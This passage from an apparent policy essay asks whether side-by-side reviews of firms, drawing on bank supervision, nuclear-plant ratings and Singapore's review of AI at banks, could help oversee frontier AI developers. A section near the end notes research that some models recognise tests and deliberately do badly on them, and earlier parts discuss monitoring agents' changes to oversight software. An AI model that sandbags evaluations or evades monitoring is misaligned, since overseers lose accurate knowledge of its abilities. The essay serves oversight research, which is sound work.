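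Developers also put very different amounts of effort into searching for incidents. Anthropic first examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It then found a fourth in a set of records it had overlooked. It later widened the search to about 481 million records, flagged 9.2 million of them for closer examination after an initial scan, and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI bases its account on Irregular's investigation and doesn't state how many runs were checked. The difference between Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's one may therefore reflect a more thorough search by Anthropic as much as worse practice.

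Incident reports and reviews work best together. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends periodic assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a serious incident. After Anthropic's discovery in July, a reviewer with access to every developer could have asked all of them within days which outside firms tested their models, which of those tests could reach the internet, and how many records they had searched and by what method. The answers would have shown which other developers were affected and which had searched too superficially for their results to be reassuring.

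Developers could answer much more quickly if testers kept better records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every test should leave a "receipt", so that a tester that discovers a fault months later could tell a client which runs had used the faulty set-up. If each run's record included the version of the test, its network settings and the person who approved them, a developer could look up the affected runs instead of searching through millions of transcripts.

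## Whether comparison finds laggards and makes them improve

If examiners had compared developers' hacking tests early in 2026, they might have found a weakness that four companies shared. Proponents of side-by-side reviews, though, usually want to find the developer that is doing worse than the rest and get it to catch up. Bank supervisors have often found the banks that lag behind without getting them to improve.

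### Three ways to be behind

Suppose reviewers ask five developers how long their staff take to read an alert about an AI agent. They could call a developer a laggard because it came last, because it was far behind the others, or because it missed a standard the reviewers set in advance. These tests can produce different results.

| Time to read an alert | Who comes last | Who is far from the group | Who misses a one-hour standard |
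|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes | The developer that takes 5 minutes | Nobody | Nobody |
| 30 minutes at four developers, 2 days at one | The slow developer | The slow developer | The slow developer |
| 2 days at all five | Nobody | Nobody | All five |
| 2 days at four developers, 30 minutes at one | The four slow developers tie | The fast developer | The four slow developers |

Rank is the least useful test for finding laggards, because some company comes last even in an excellent group. Distance from the group is closer to what people mean by a laggard, but it can single out the only company that does the job properly. Measuring companies against a standard works best, and an examiner can do this for one company without examining the others. Comparison can still show that a standard is achievable, as it did in the European Central Bank's climate review.

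### The arithmetic of small groups

With only five companies, reviewers cannot use a common statistical rule to decide which ones are too far behind. The rule flags any value more than two standard deviations from the mean (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average), and no value in a set of five can be that far from the mean.

The reason is that a very bad result pulls the average towards itself and also widens the spread. Suppose n companies all have the same result except one, which differs from the rest by d. The mean shifts by d/n towards the odd company, leaving it d(n−1)/n away. The sample standard deviation is d/√n, so the odd company is (n−1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, however bad its result is. Any variation among the other companies makes this figure smaller.

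For example, if four developers take one day to read their alerts and the fifth takes 100, the mean is 20.8 days and the standard deviation is 44.3. The fifth developer is 1.79 standard deviations above the mean. If it took 1,000 days, it would still be 1.79 standard deviations above it.

| Number of firms | Largest possible distance from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 4 (METR's review) | 1.50 |
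| 5 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 2.04 |
| 8 (the largest US banks) | 2.47 |
| 25 (the Federal Reserve's pay review) | 4.80 |

A second laggard can also make the first harder to detect. If two of eight banks are equally far behind six identical ones, each is only 1.62 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule misses both.

Real figures show the same problem. The table below gives the losses that twelve large firms had recorded on their assets from the third quarter of 2007 to the first quarter of 2008, as a share of their capital. It uses data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *FRBNY Observations on the Role of Supervision in the Current Financial Crisis* (2008), a confidential internal note written that July, which defined capital slightly differently for banks and for securities firms.

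| Firm | Losses as a share of capital | What happened in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | 129% | The Swiss government rescued it in October |
| Merrill Lynch | 112% | It agreed in September to sell itself to Bank of America |
| Morgan Stanley | 38% | It took capital from the US government in October |
| Citigroup | 33% | It took government capital in October and needed a second rescue in November |
| Credit Suisse | 32% | It raised capital from outside investors in October |
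| Lehman Brothers | 28% | It went bankrupt in September |
| Bear Stearns | 24% | It had agreed in March to sell itself to JPMorgan |
| Deutsche Bank | 12% | It took no government capital |
| Goldman Sachs | 9% | It took capital from the US government in October |
| Wachovia | 9% | It came close to failing and agreed in October to sell itself to Wells Fargo |
| Bank of America | 7% | It took capital from the US government in October |
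| JPMorgan | 5% | It took capital from the US government in October |

The mean is 36.5% and the standard deviation is 41 percentage points. UBS is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule flags it. Merrill Lynch is only 1.8 above, so the rule does not flag it, even though its losses exceeded its capital. A reviewer who expected firms not to lose all their capital in nine months would have flagged both.

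The choice of measure matters even more. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns had smaller losses than average but collapsed when lenders stopped trusting them. Wachovia looked as sound as Goldman Sachs, but its worst losses, on home loans, had yet to appear in its accounts. A reviewer of AI developers could make a similar mistake by comparing how fast staff read alerts when the danger was that some agents produced no alerts.

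Reviewers therefore have to rely on judgement, and some supervisors defend horizontal reviews on that basis. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who used to run its supervision, sees them as a way to ground judgements in comparable evidence and to treat banks consistently. In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025), he maintains that they were never meant to impose rigid benchmarks. He had reason to present the reviews favourably, because he was arguing against his colleagues' plans to limit them.

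### Reviews that missed the danger

The New York Fed led several horizontal reviews in the years before the financial crisis. Their subjects included stress testing, liquidity and how firms valued complex products, and firms turned out to be weak in all three.

The supervisors still missed the holdings that did the most damage. Banks had packaged mortgages into securities and divided the securities into slices, called tranches, that absorbed losses in a fixed order. Several banks kept very large amounts of the super-senior tranche, which was the last to absorb losses, because they believed it was almost risk-free.

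The Federal Reserve Bank of New York said its work on stress tests had focused too much on whether a firm could cope with its own trouble and too little on shocks that hit every firm. The firms' emergency funding plans generally had the same gap. If every firm's plan omits the same risk, a reviewer who compares the plans will not find a laggard.

Other weaknesses lay in the firms' culture and in how well senior managers understood the business. These did not appear in formal structures such as reporting lines, and they were harder to see while the economy was growing. Similarly, a chart that names the person who can stop a release could mislead someone reviewing an AI developer, if everyone at the company knows she would never dare to stop one.

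The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reached a similar view in *Financial Regulation*. It found that regulators had carried out horizontal examinations of stress testing, credit risk and mortgage-backed securities, but had not consistently used the results to look for risks to the whole financial system. Each examiner might have known that one bank held a lot of mortgage debt without anyone adding up the total across banks.

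The New York Fed responded by asking for more horizontal reviews, on narrower subjects. It hoped that frequent checks on how firms valued particular assets would expose "negative outliers". It also credited its earlier work with improving how firms managed their dealings with hedge funds. The note is fairly persuasive about the failures because it was private self-criticism, but less persuasive about the successes, for which it provides little evidence.

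### What separated better firms from worse

In autumn 2007, after the first heavy losses had appeared, seven agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States compared how large financial firms were coping. They sent the same long questionnaire to eleven banks and securities firms whose results so far ranged from good to bad, and met the firms' senior managers in November. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) identified four practices that tended to separate the better firms from the worse.

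| Practice | Firms that did better | Firms that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Senior managers and business units discussed risks together, and some saw the danger by mid-2006 | Units made decisions alone, and some of these increased the risk |
| Valuing securities | They made their own estimates and sometimes sold a small part of a holding to test the price | They relied on credit ratings and kept super-senior tranches at or near full value |
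| Managing cash | They charged each unit for the cash it might suddenly need | Some wrote emergency plans from incomplete information |
| Measuring risk | They used several measures and could change the assumptions quickly | They depended on particular measures with outdated assumptions that nobody challenged |

Proponents of horizontal reviews hope for results like this, because an examiner could now ask one of the weaker firms why it relied on a rating agency when its competitors did their own analysis.

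A weakness of this method is that the supervisors knew which firms had lost money before they looked for the differences, and with only eleven firms, some practices could match the losses by chance. If they had asked about 40 practices that had nothing to do with the losses, and each firm had an even chance of following each one, an average of about one practice would still have matched the results at nine or more firms. The finding on valuation is more believable than a lucky match, because trusting a rating could plausibly leave a bank with losses it did not expect. The other findings also make sense, but similar reasoning could have supported many practices that happened to fit.

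The supervisors were blunter in private. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later quoted from the New York Fed's minutes of a 2007 meeting. According to the minutes, one firm's decentralised structure had "created silos", and the size of its exposure had surprised many of its senior managers and directors. The quotations do not name the firm, but the commission's chairman used them at a hearing where Citigroup's former leaders testified. If the firm was Citigroup, the supervisors had recognised its weaknesses about a year before its second rescue.

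It is harder to say how the rest of the sample fared, because the supervisors did not name the firms. The Senior Supervisors Group called its work an interim assessment and stressed that it had finished the analysis before the turmoil was over. Every firm in the sample could fund itself through the end of 2007. Ten days after the report came out, Bear Stearns agreed to sell itself because it could no longer fund itself.

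The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) reported that market stresses had affected nearly all major global institutions and that most had needed some form of assistance. Being better than its peers in 2007 probably helped a firm, but not enough to make it safe in 2008.

### Fourteen firms with the same fault

In late 2010, the Federal Reserve and three other US agencies examined 14 mortgage servicers, companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures for lenders. Court cases and newspapers had already revealed that employees at some servicers were signing sworn statements about borrowers' debts without checking them. The examiners visited all 14 and read about 2,800 foreclosure files.

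According to the agencies' 2011 report, *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices*, every servicer had serious weaknesses. They had too few trained staff, handled documents badly and did not properly supervise the law firms they hired. The borrowers in the sample were generally far behind on their payments, so the review did not show that servicers were routinely taking homes from people who had paid. But the files could not reveal some kinds of harm, such as when a borrower had been wrongly refused a cheaper loan.

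Ranking the servicers would have achieved little, because the law already required anyone who swears to a fact to know that it is true, and the examiners could see that all 14 were at fault by that standard. Comparing them showed how widespread the problem was. A careless manager might explain false statements at one servicer, but serious weaknesses at all 14 mean that something is wrong with how the industry works.

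The press, not the examiners, discovered the practice. The review was still worthwhile because the examiners could demand the other servicers' files, which reporters could not have done. A review of AI developers after a public incident could be useful for the same reason.

### An outlier that everyone could see

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw a large part of their money in two days. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, reported that about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, against an average of 41% at large banks. Uninsured depositors have the most reason to run at the first sign of trouble. SVB also had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for its peers.

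In mid-February 2023, staff briefed the Federal Reserve's governors on how rising interest rates were affecting banks and drew particular attention to Silicon Valley Bank. Comparison had identified the right bank, but less than a month before it failed.

SVB's rapid growth had made the earlier comparisons harder. It roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and in 2021 it moved from the Federal Reserve's programme for regional banks to the one for larger banks. Such a bank can look acceptable beside small banks and then, within months, weak beside large ones. A young AI developer whose models suddenly caught up with the frontier would be just as hard to compare. Its security might have been normal for a start-up a year earlier, and reviewers would have to decide quickly which companies to compare it with.

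### Knowing about a problem and fixing it

These cases support a modest version of the second premise. Comparison can identify some laggards and show how common a fault is, if reviewers ask the right questions. The third premise, that laggards then improve, has held true less often.

Before the financial crisis, the New York Fed's reviews had raised concerns about firms' exposure to rare but very large losses, but by its own account the New York Fed did not try to change that exposure substantially. GAO found that regulators had identified many weaknesses in stress testing at several large institutions, but in a limited review it found no case where regulators had pushed firms aggressively to improve as a result.

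According to the trade publication Investment Executive, the regulators told GAO that they had held back from forceful action on weak oversight by senior managers because the firms were financially strong and had presented plans for change. Both reasons could easily apply to a lagging AI developer. A reviewer will find it awkward to insist on faster progress if the developer's models are selling well, nothing has yet gone wrong and it has a plan to improve its monitoring by next year.

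The weakness in stress testing persisted after the crisis began. In 2009, regulators ran a common stress test on the largest American banks. Regulators and bank officials told GAO that the banks' own earlier tests had not comprehensively stressed their portfolios.

SVB's supervisors moved slowly as well. They issued six findings on the bank's liquidity management in late 2021 and three more, on its board, risk management and internal audit, in May 2022. They began preparing an enforcement agreement that summer but had not finished it when the bank failed. In its review, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make sure SVB fixed its problems quickly.

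In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard professor and former Federal Reserve governor, doubts that more determined leaders would be enough to prevent such failures. He notes that the shortcomings at SVB and two other failed banks lasted for years, under officials appointed by both parties. He suspects that efforts to make supervision more systematic can discourage examiners from using their judgement. That is a serious objection to a programme of horizontal reviews, which uses common questions and vetting meetings. An examiner who has seen something alarming at one bank may have to wait for the next planned review of the subject. Tarullo also cautions, fairly, against reading too much into a few case studies, because the banks that supervisors quietly saved never become case studies.

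Publishing a comparison did not bring quick results either. In October 2009, the Senior Supervisors Group found that many firms had still not fully dealt with the problems it had described 19 months earlier. This was partly because changing such complicated firms was expensive and required expertise, and partly because the worsening crisis gave managers more urgent things to do. It was therefore a hard test of whether comparison leads to improvement, although a crisis is also when improvement matters most.

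The same supervisors had asked 20 firms to assess themselves against recommendations from several studies. Most firms reported full or partial compliance with most of the recommendations. The supervisors judged these assessments too positive overall and concluded that the firms still had substantial work to do. Reviewers who let AI developers certify their own improvements should expect overly positive assessments too.

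The foreclosure review had faster consequences. In April 2011, a few months after the fieldwork, the agencies issued enforcement orders against all 14 servicers. The orders required them to correct their procedures and to hire consultants to look for borrowers they had harmed. Orders can make every firm act at once, but the consultants' work became so slow and expensive that in 2013 the agencies replaced most of it with payments to borrowers.

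### What studies of supervision have found

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) provides some of the best evidence that supervision makes banks safer. Supervisors spend more time on risky banks, so a simple comparison would make it look as if supervision caused the risk. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser had to overcome this problem.

The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and the largest banks in each district get more of its supervisors' time than banks of similar size elsewhere. A medium-sized bank might be one of the largest in a district with few big banks but rank much lower in another. The researchers matched banks that were otherwise alike and compared those near the top of their district with those further down. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more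 slowly or earn lower profits.

Barr cites this study in his defence of supervision, and it supports the general case. But the extra attention included everything supervisors do, from regular meetings to examinations of a single bank. The study therefore cannot show how much horizontal reviews contributed, or whether supervisors would have achieved more by spending the same hours on one bank at a time.

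No study appears to have isolated the effect of a thematic review of working practices. The nearest evidence comes from a review of assets, in which the European Central Bank checked asset quality at about 130 of the largest euro area banks before it began supervising them in 2014. Abbassi, Iyer, Peydró and Soto studied banks in Germany and found that those under review cut their holdings of risky securities after the review was announced, then bought risky securities again once it ended. Some banks outside the review bought the securities that the reviewed banks were selling.

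A developer could change its working practices for a few weeks to look better in a review, though this is harder than briefly changing a portfolio of bonds. If it knew reviewers were coming in March, it could move ten engineers to reading alerts on 1 March and send them back to their old jobs on 1 April. Reviewers could guard against this by requesting records from the months before they announced the subject, and by asking the same questions again six months later.

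### The nuclear industry's private ratings

American nuclear power companies have compared themselves with one another for more than 40 years. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a rating from 1 (best) to 5.

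INPO keeps its ratings from the public but has used them in private to embarrass the chief executives of poorly rated plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives everyone's ratings by name.

Even this was not always enough to make a plant improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then judged the company's recovery plan inadequate. Early in 1988, INPO's president wrote to the company's directors, calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry. The company's two most senior executives soon left,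 and the plant restarted in 1989.

INPO had identified Peach Bottom as a laggard long before the shutdown, which is good evidence that comparison finds laggards. The case also suggests that private criticism from peers works much better at making them improve when a regulator can close the plant. Directors might have ignored another bad rating, but they could not ignore a closed reactor that cost its owner money every day.

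Other forces helped. The industry's own insurer took INPO's ratings into account when it set premiums, so a poor rating could raise a company's premiums. Because the companies mostly sold electricity in separate regions, they had little reason to hide good ideas from one another. They also knew that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the following decades, but the government was tightening its rules at the same time, and there was no group of plants outside INPO to compare them with.

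### What would push a lagging AI developer

AI developers face weaker versions of most of these pressures. The grades that outside organisations give them have hardly changed since 2025, and a voluntary review has no equivalent to the European Central Bank's threat of daily penalties.

A private finding could still have some effect if it reached people with the authority to act on it. In its July 2008 note, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wanted more structured follow-up at more senior levels of the banks, and at Peach Bottom, INPO took the matter to people above the executives. Reviewers of AI developers could send their findings to the board of directors and agree on the date of a second visit before the first one began. A developer might refuse, but refusing would be harder to justify than ignoring a report nobody planned to follow up.

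Staff may be the most underrated source of pressure. The head of security at a lagging developer has probably been asking for a bigger budget, and could quickly persuade management with a letter showing that three competitors already separate their model weights from the rest of the network. Engineers with sought-after skills could also threaten to leave, but only if they heard about the result.

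Insurers could charge a careless developer more, as they did with nuclear plants, but only if the developer wants insurance. A very rich company can pay for ordinary accidents itself, and no policy would be large enough to cover the worst ones. The nuclear companies jointly owned their insurer, which gave the careful ones a direct stake in how safely the others operated. Frontier developers do not appear to have a similar arrangement.

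Customers would press hardest on the themes that affect them. A hospital that buys an AI system wants to know whether its patients' records are safe, and might switch suppliers after a bad result. It has much less reason to care whether the developer monitors the agents used by the developer's own researchers. Reviewers therefore could not rely on customers to punish laggards on internal deployment.

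Competition could raise or lower safety standards. A developer with strong security might advertise it and force others to keep up. But a laggard that spends less on safety can release its next model sooner, and a leader that loses customers as a result may relax its own standards. Nuclear companies rarely faced that temptation, but AI developers share their fear that one company's accident will bring restrictions on everyone. That fear is likely to be strongest just after something has gone wrong.

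A developer is therefore less likely to improve if it has to give up more to do so. One that learns its alerts go unread for two days, while its competitors read theirs within the hour, will probably fix this within weeks, because the change is easy and the comparison is embarrassing. If the fix means holding back a model for three months while a rival releases one, the banking and nuclear cases give little reason to think that a poor result would be enough unless somebody can order the delay.

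## Whether the practice that spreads is good practice

A developer that learns it is behind will probably start by copying the leader. That helps only if the fourth premise is true and the practice a review presents as a model is good in itself.

### How a habit becomes a requirement

Suppose reviewers are examining how each developer checks changes that AI agents make to the company's monitoring software. A supervisory expectation might be that a person reads 80% of the changes before they take effect, while a peer benchmark might be the group's average or its best member's figure. A published good practice describes something the reviewers saw at one company and thought others could learn from, and no company has to adopt it.

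A practice can become an expectation without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose one developer has two people read every change, and the reviewers praise this in their report. Other developers adopt it because it is the one method they know the reviewers like. At the next review, four of the five companies use two readers, so the fifth seems to be behind. The reviewers then add the method to their guidance because nearly everyone already follows it, even though nobody has tested whether two readers catch more mistakes than one.

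Keeping a standard non-binding does little to stop this. Tarullo observes that most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding but usually changes what banks do.

### Five invented developers

Suppose people at five developers review 95, 90, 60, 55 and 20% of the changes that agents make to monitoring software, and the expected share is 80%. A reviewer who looks for an obvious straggler will pick out only the developer at 20%, although three developers fall below 80%.

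Now suppose all five review between 40 and 50%. No developer stands out, so a reviewer who only ranks them has nothing to report, even though all five are far below the expectation.

| Standard | Who falls short at 95, 90, 60, 55 and 20% | Who falls short at 50, 47, 45, 43 and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Not far behind the rest | One developer | Nobody |
| The group's median | Two (the median is 60%) | Two (the median is 45%) |
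| The group's average | Three (the average is 64%) | Two (the average is 45%) |
| The best developer | Four | Four |
| The expectation of 80% | Three | All five |

In the first group, the same three developers happen to fall below both the average and the expectation, but the two standards soon diverge if the reviewers return every year. Suppose the three weaker developers rise to the average of 64%. The average is then 75.4%, so they are behind again. If they catch up once more, it rises to 82.2%, which is above the expectation. By the sixth review it has passed 90%, and the developer that began in second place is now behind too. The average keeps rising towards 95% even though the leader has not changed anything.

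The median has the opposite fault. Once the two developers below the 60% median reach it, no developer is below it, so the pressure to improve stops while three of the five are still 20 points short of the expectation.

An expectation avoids both problems, but it can also be wrong. Suppose each developer's agents make 1,000 of these changes a day, and each developer has ten people who spend eight hours a day reading them. A developer that reviews 95% of the changes can spend about five minutes on each. One that reviews 20% can spend 24 minutes on each, and if it is good at picking out the riskiest 200, it might catch more of the dangerous changes than the first. A horizontal reviewer who forced the second developer to review 80% would cut its time per change to six minutes.

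Bank supervisors have a similar difficulty. As Tarullo explains, nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so regulators use substitutes such as its capital. The share of changes reviewed is likewise a substitute for the number of dangerous changes that get through. But banks have detailed capital rules, which reflect a decision about how much risk society will accept in return for more lending. Nobody has made a comparable decision for frontier AI, so a reviewer who chose 80% would have little to base it on.

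### Singapore's review of AI at banks

In Singapore, a review turned into a standard. In mid-2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, carried out a thematic review of how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. That December, it published the good practices it had seen in an information paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*.

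Banks kept inventories of the AI they used so that they could find every system affected by a fault. They also judged how much each use of AI mattered. A bank might consider how much harm an error could do, how complicated the model was and how heavily staff relied on it. By those criteria, a model that approves loans on its own needs more checking than one that drafts internal emails. MAS encouraged other financial institutions to refer to the paper.

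In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, with comments open until the end of January 2026. Under the draft, institutions would be expected to keep an inventory and to assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Less than a year after its paper described these steps as good practice at some banks, MAS was proposing to expect them of insurers and fund managers as well.

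An institution that ignores MAS guidelines commits no offence. But MAS can take the lapse into account when it assesses the institution's risk, so few institutions are likely to treat the guidelines as optional.

MAS handled the change fairly well. It published its findings and the proposed standard, and asked the affected firms for comments before settling it. It also proposed to apply the guidelines in proportion to each institution's size and use of AI. This matters because a method that suits a large bank can overwhelm a small fund manager. The weak point is the evidence. Common sense suggests that inventories help, but a review of this kind can establish that well-run banks keep them without showing that banks with inventories have fewer accidents. Reviewers of frontier developers would have the same problem, with fewer companies to learn from.

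### Why the Federal Reserve cut back

American banks have complained that examiners turn practices into standards without such consultation. PwC, a consultancy that advises banks, calls this "regulation through supervision" in *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025). It argues that examiners can use horizontal examinations to dictate how banks design their controls, even where the design doesn't suit a bank's business or risks. An agency that writes a rule has to publish a draft and answer comments, but an examiner can create something close to a rule without those steps by sending the same criticism to eight banks.

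PwC also objects to the time and effort that examinations require. It says that planning an examination, carrying it out and drafting any enforcement action can take up to two years, and that much of the effort goes into paperwork. It points out that Federal Reserve staff spent more than 20,000 hours supervising Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 and still did not respond forcefully enough to the risks that led to the bank's failure.

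Another objection is that the standard keeps rising. If examiners treat the best bank's practice as the minimum, every improvement at one bank becomes a deficiency at the others, as in the example of the five developers. Banks might then spend heavily on controls that add little safety, and the best bank would have a reason to stop experimenting, because examiners would soon require every bank to adopt whatever worked.

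The Federal Reserve's leaders accepted much of this case. On 29 October 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) introduced the limits on horizontal reviews that the April 2026 memo later repeated. The deputy director had to find that a review was worth its costs, either for the safety of the reviewed banks or for the stability of the financial system, and staff could not use the best bank as the standard. Staff also had to give the reviewed banks the results in confidence, including comparisons across the group.

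The Federal Reserve (2025) released the memo on 18 November. *Federal Reserve Releases Internal Memo Outlining Changed Approach to Bank Supervision* (2025), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes the change as a presumption against horizontal reviews. The change applies to the eight largest banks and to the next tier, which had 33 banks at the end of 2025.

In the same memo, Aiken and Williams told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, such as large potential losses on loans, and not to give excessive attention to processes, procedures and documentation. Horizontal reviews mostly compare processes, so many of them would be hard to justify under that instruction even without the memo's clause limiting such reviews.

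Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, presented the new approach as "sharpening" the Federal Reserve's focus. In *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, a speech to Californian bankers in January 2026, she argued that every institution differs in its products, its markets and the risks it poses. She said she had also seen well-intended supervision drift towards subjective, politicised or tangential issues. The industry welcomed the approach, and Rugaber and Sweet (2025), in *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines on supervision*, quote the head of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, who said banks are most resilient when examiners put material financial risks ahead of "check-the-box compliance exercises".

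### Barr's defence

Barr, Bowman's predecessor, replied on the day the memo came out. He first argued that horizontal reviews reveal new risks early. Financial risks change faster than the rules do, and by comparing several banks, supervisors can notice a pattern, or a way for trouble at one bank to make things worse at another, that they would miss by looking at any one bank alone. For example, an examiner may see one bank's heavy new lending to private credit funds as an ordinary business decision, but if six banks start doing this in the same year, they could all suffer when the funds get into difficulty.

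Barr also argued from consistency and fairness, and thought that reviews could highlight sound practices without making them uniform requirements.

He also disagreed with the emphasis on financial results. He said that before weak management causes a shortage of capital or cash, it usually shows up in unclear responsibilities or in warnings that never reach senior managers. If he is right, an examiner who waits for a material financial risk will often catch the problem late.

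Bowman and Barr differ less on peer benchmarks than their speeches suggest. Bowman's staff forbade examiners to use the best bank as the standard, and Barr maintained that horizontal reviews were never supposed to work that way. They disagree about whether examiners did it anyway, and outsiders can't settle that because the letters to banks are confidential.

Allowing horizontal reviews only as exceptions goes much further than banning best-peer standards. The Federal Reserve could have kept the reviews and enforced the ban. To justify going further, it would have to argue that the reviews cost too much, or that examiners who see the best practice will hold every bank to it whatever their instructions. The second argument is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement to show banks the comparisons. A bank that learns that seven competitors do more than it does will feel pressure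 to copy them, even if no examiner mentions it.

Bowman's argument that institutions are distinct applies only partly to AI developers, which organise their work differently but train similar models and worry about similar misuse. The cost argument is also weaker for AI, since developers have not yet gone through a decade of overlapping examinations. The warning about unwritten standards applies best, because reviewers of AI developers would have so few written ones.

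### What has happened since

Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reports, citing people familiar with the division, that some examiners took the new direction as an instruction to go easy on banks. Several people also said that the Federal Reserve had sidelined some examiners or taken them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. The accounts are anonymous and come from an organisation that was cutting its supervision staff by 30%, so they may overstate the effect. Still, an examiner who feared being sidelined would be unlikely to propose a review of eight banks at once.

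In April 2026, Guynn and Williams replaced the memo with a longer one. They kept the clause on horizontal reviews and made it harder to issue a supervisory finding. Staff can now base a finding on a threat to a bank's safety only if they determine that the weakness would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition if left alone, or that it has already done significant harm. For lesser weaknesses, examiners can make an observation, which the bank is free to ignore.

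According to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), the Federal Reserve also began in February to check every outstanding finding about a bank's safety. By the end of March, it had closed some and downgraded others to observations.

In his June speech *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, Barr (2026) warned that fewer staff and fewer horizontal reviews "may leave us unable to uncover key issues". He noted that outstanding findings at the largest banks had fallen by about half between 2024 and the end of 2025, and that the share of large banks rated as well managed had doubled. These figures can't show whether limiting the reviews did harm. The Federal Reserve had changed its rating rules, and a bank can lose a finding because it fixed the problem or because examiners stopped counting it. The effects of missing a risk could also take years to appear.

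In October, Bowman announced that five regional leaders would take charge of supervision, which is currently organized by the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* reports that she blamed the heavy use of committees for causing delays and discouraging examiners from acting promptly. Her criticism would apply to horizontal reviews, in which a committee chooses the subjects and senior staff settle the findings in meetings.

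Bowman expects the new structure to make supervision more consistent, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). Barr claims consistency as one of the benefits of horizontal reviews. A regional leader could ensure that examiners within a region apply the same standards, but someone would still have to compare banks in different regions.

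The Federal Reserve does not appear to have published how many horizontal reviews the deputy director has approved or refused, so it is hard to tell whether the exception is narrow.

Reviewers of AI developers should be careful about borrowing bank supervisors' new test for findings. The test concerns harm to the bank's own finances, which makes some sense because supervisors are trying to prevent bank failures. But a test based on a developer's finances would leave out most of the harm a safety review is meant to prevent, since a developer could let an agent damage thousands of other companies' computers and remain highly profitable.

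### When everyone copies the same method

If a review persuades every firm to adopt the same method, even a good one, they will all share its blind spots. People who study bank stress tests have worried about this for years.

In the Federal Reserve's stress tests, large American banks estimate their losses with their own models, and the Fed makes separate estimates with its own. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Fed, warned in 2013 that if all the banks adopted the Fed's models, the result would be a "model monoculture" in which one error could affect them all. In 2019, the Fed gave the same danger as a reason for not publishing its models in full. It said banks might copy the models instead of learning to measure their own risks, and might all buy whatever assets the models treated as safe.

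Two studies give the worry some support. Glasserman and Tangirala, in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), compared the losses projected for the same banks in 2013 and 2014 and found them almost perfectly correlated. A bank could make a good guess at its next result from the previous year's, so the test was probably revealing less new information.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) describes an earlier and much worse case. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large companies that guaranteed American mortgages, used one stress test to decide how much capital each needed. It never updated its model of how borrowers would behave, and it assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Each fault led it to underestimate losses badly. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008.

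The mortgage case shows the harm a shared test can do when nobody revises it. It is weaker evidence about copying among firms, because the regulator imposed the test on both companies. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether banks' own models have become more alike, because banks keep them private.

### Whether this applies to AI safety tests

The open network connection at Irregular, which ran hacking tests for four developers, was an error of this kind. The developers ended up with the same fault because they had hired the same specialist, not because they had copied one another's method.

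Tests shared by all developers could fail together in other ways. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes research showing that some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. If developers all used the same artificial-looking tasks, a model that had learned to recognise those tasks could fool every developer. The paper also warns that a way past one developer's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company's internal review can respond. That risk would be greater if a review had led them all to install the same safeguards.

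Using the same test everywhere is not always worse, though. Suppose five developers have each trained a model with the same dangerous ability, and each developer's test has a 20% chance of missing it. The table compares five tests that fail independently with a single shared test that either works at all five developers or fails at all five.

| Tests | Chance that at least one developer misses the danger | Chance that all five miss it |
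|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated tests, each with a 20% chance of missing | 67% | 0.03% |
| One shared test with a 20% chance of missing | 20% | 20% |
| One shared test with a 5% chance of missing | 5% | 5% |

Bank supervisors mainly fear that all the large banks will fail at once, because the economy can usually survive the failure of one. For AI, the chance that at least one developer's test fails may matter more. If a single release could cause a catastrophe, five developers using five different tests have five chances to miss the danger, and it would be safer for all of them to share one good test.

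Using different tests is valuable if developers warn each other about the dangers they find. If five developers use unrelated tests, at least one will almost certainly detect the danger, and the other four could then look for it in their own models, but if all five use the same test and it misses the danger, nobody can warn the others. So a review that makes tests more alike does the most harm where developers already share what they find, and may do some good where they don't.

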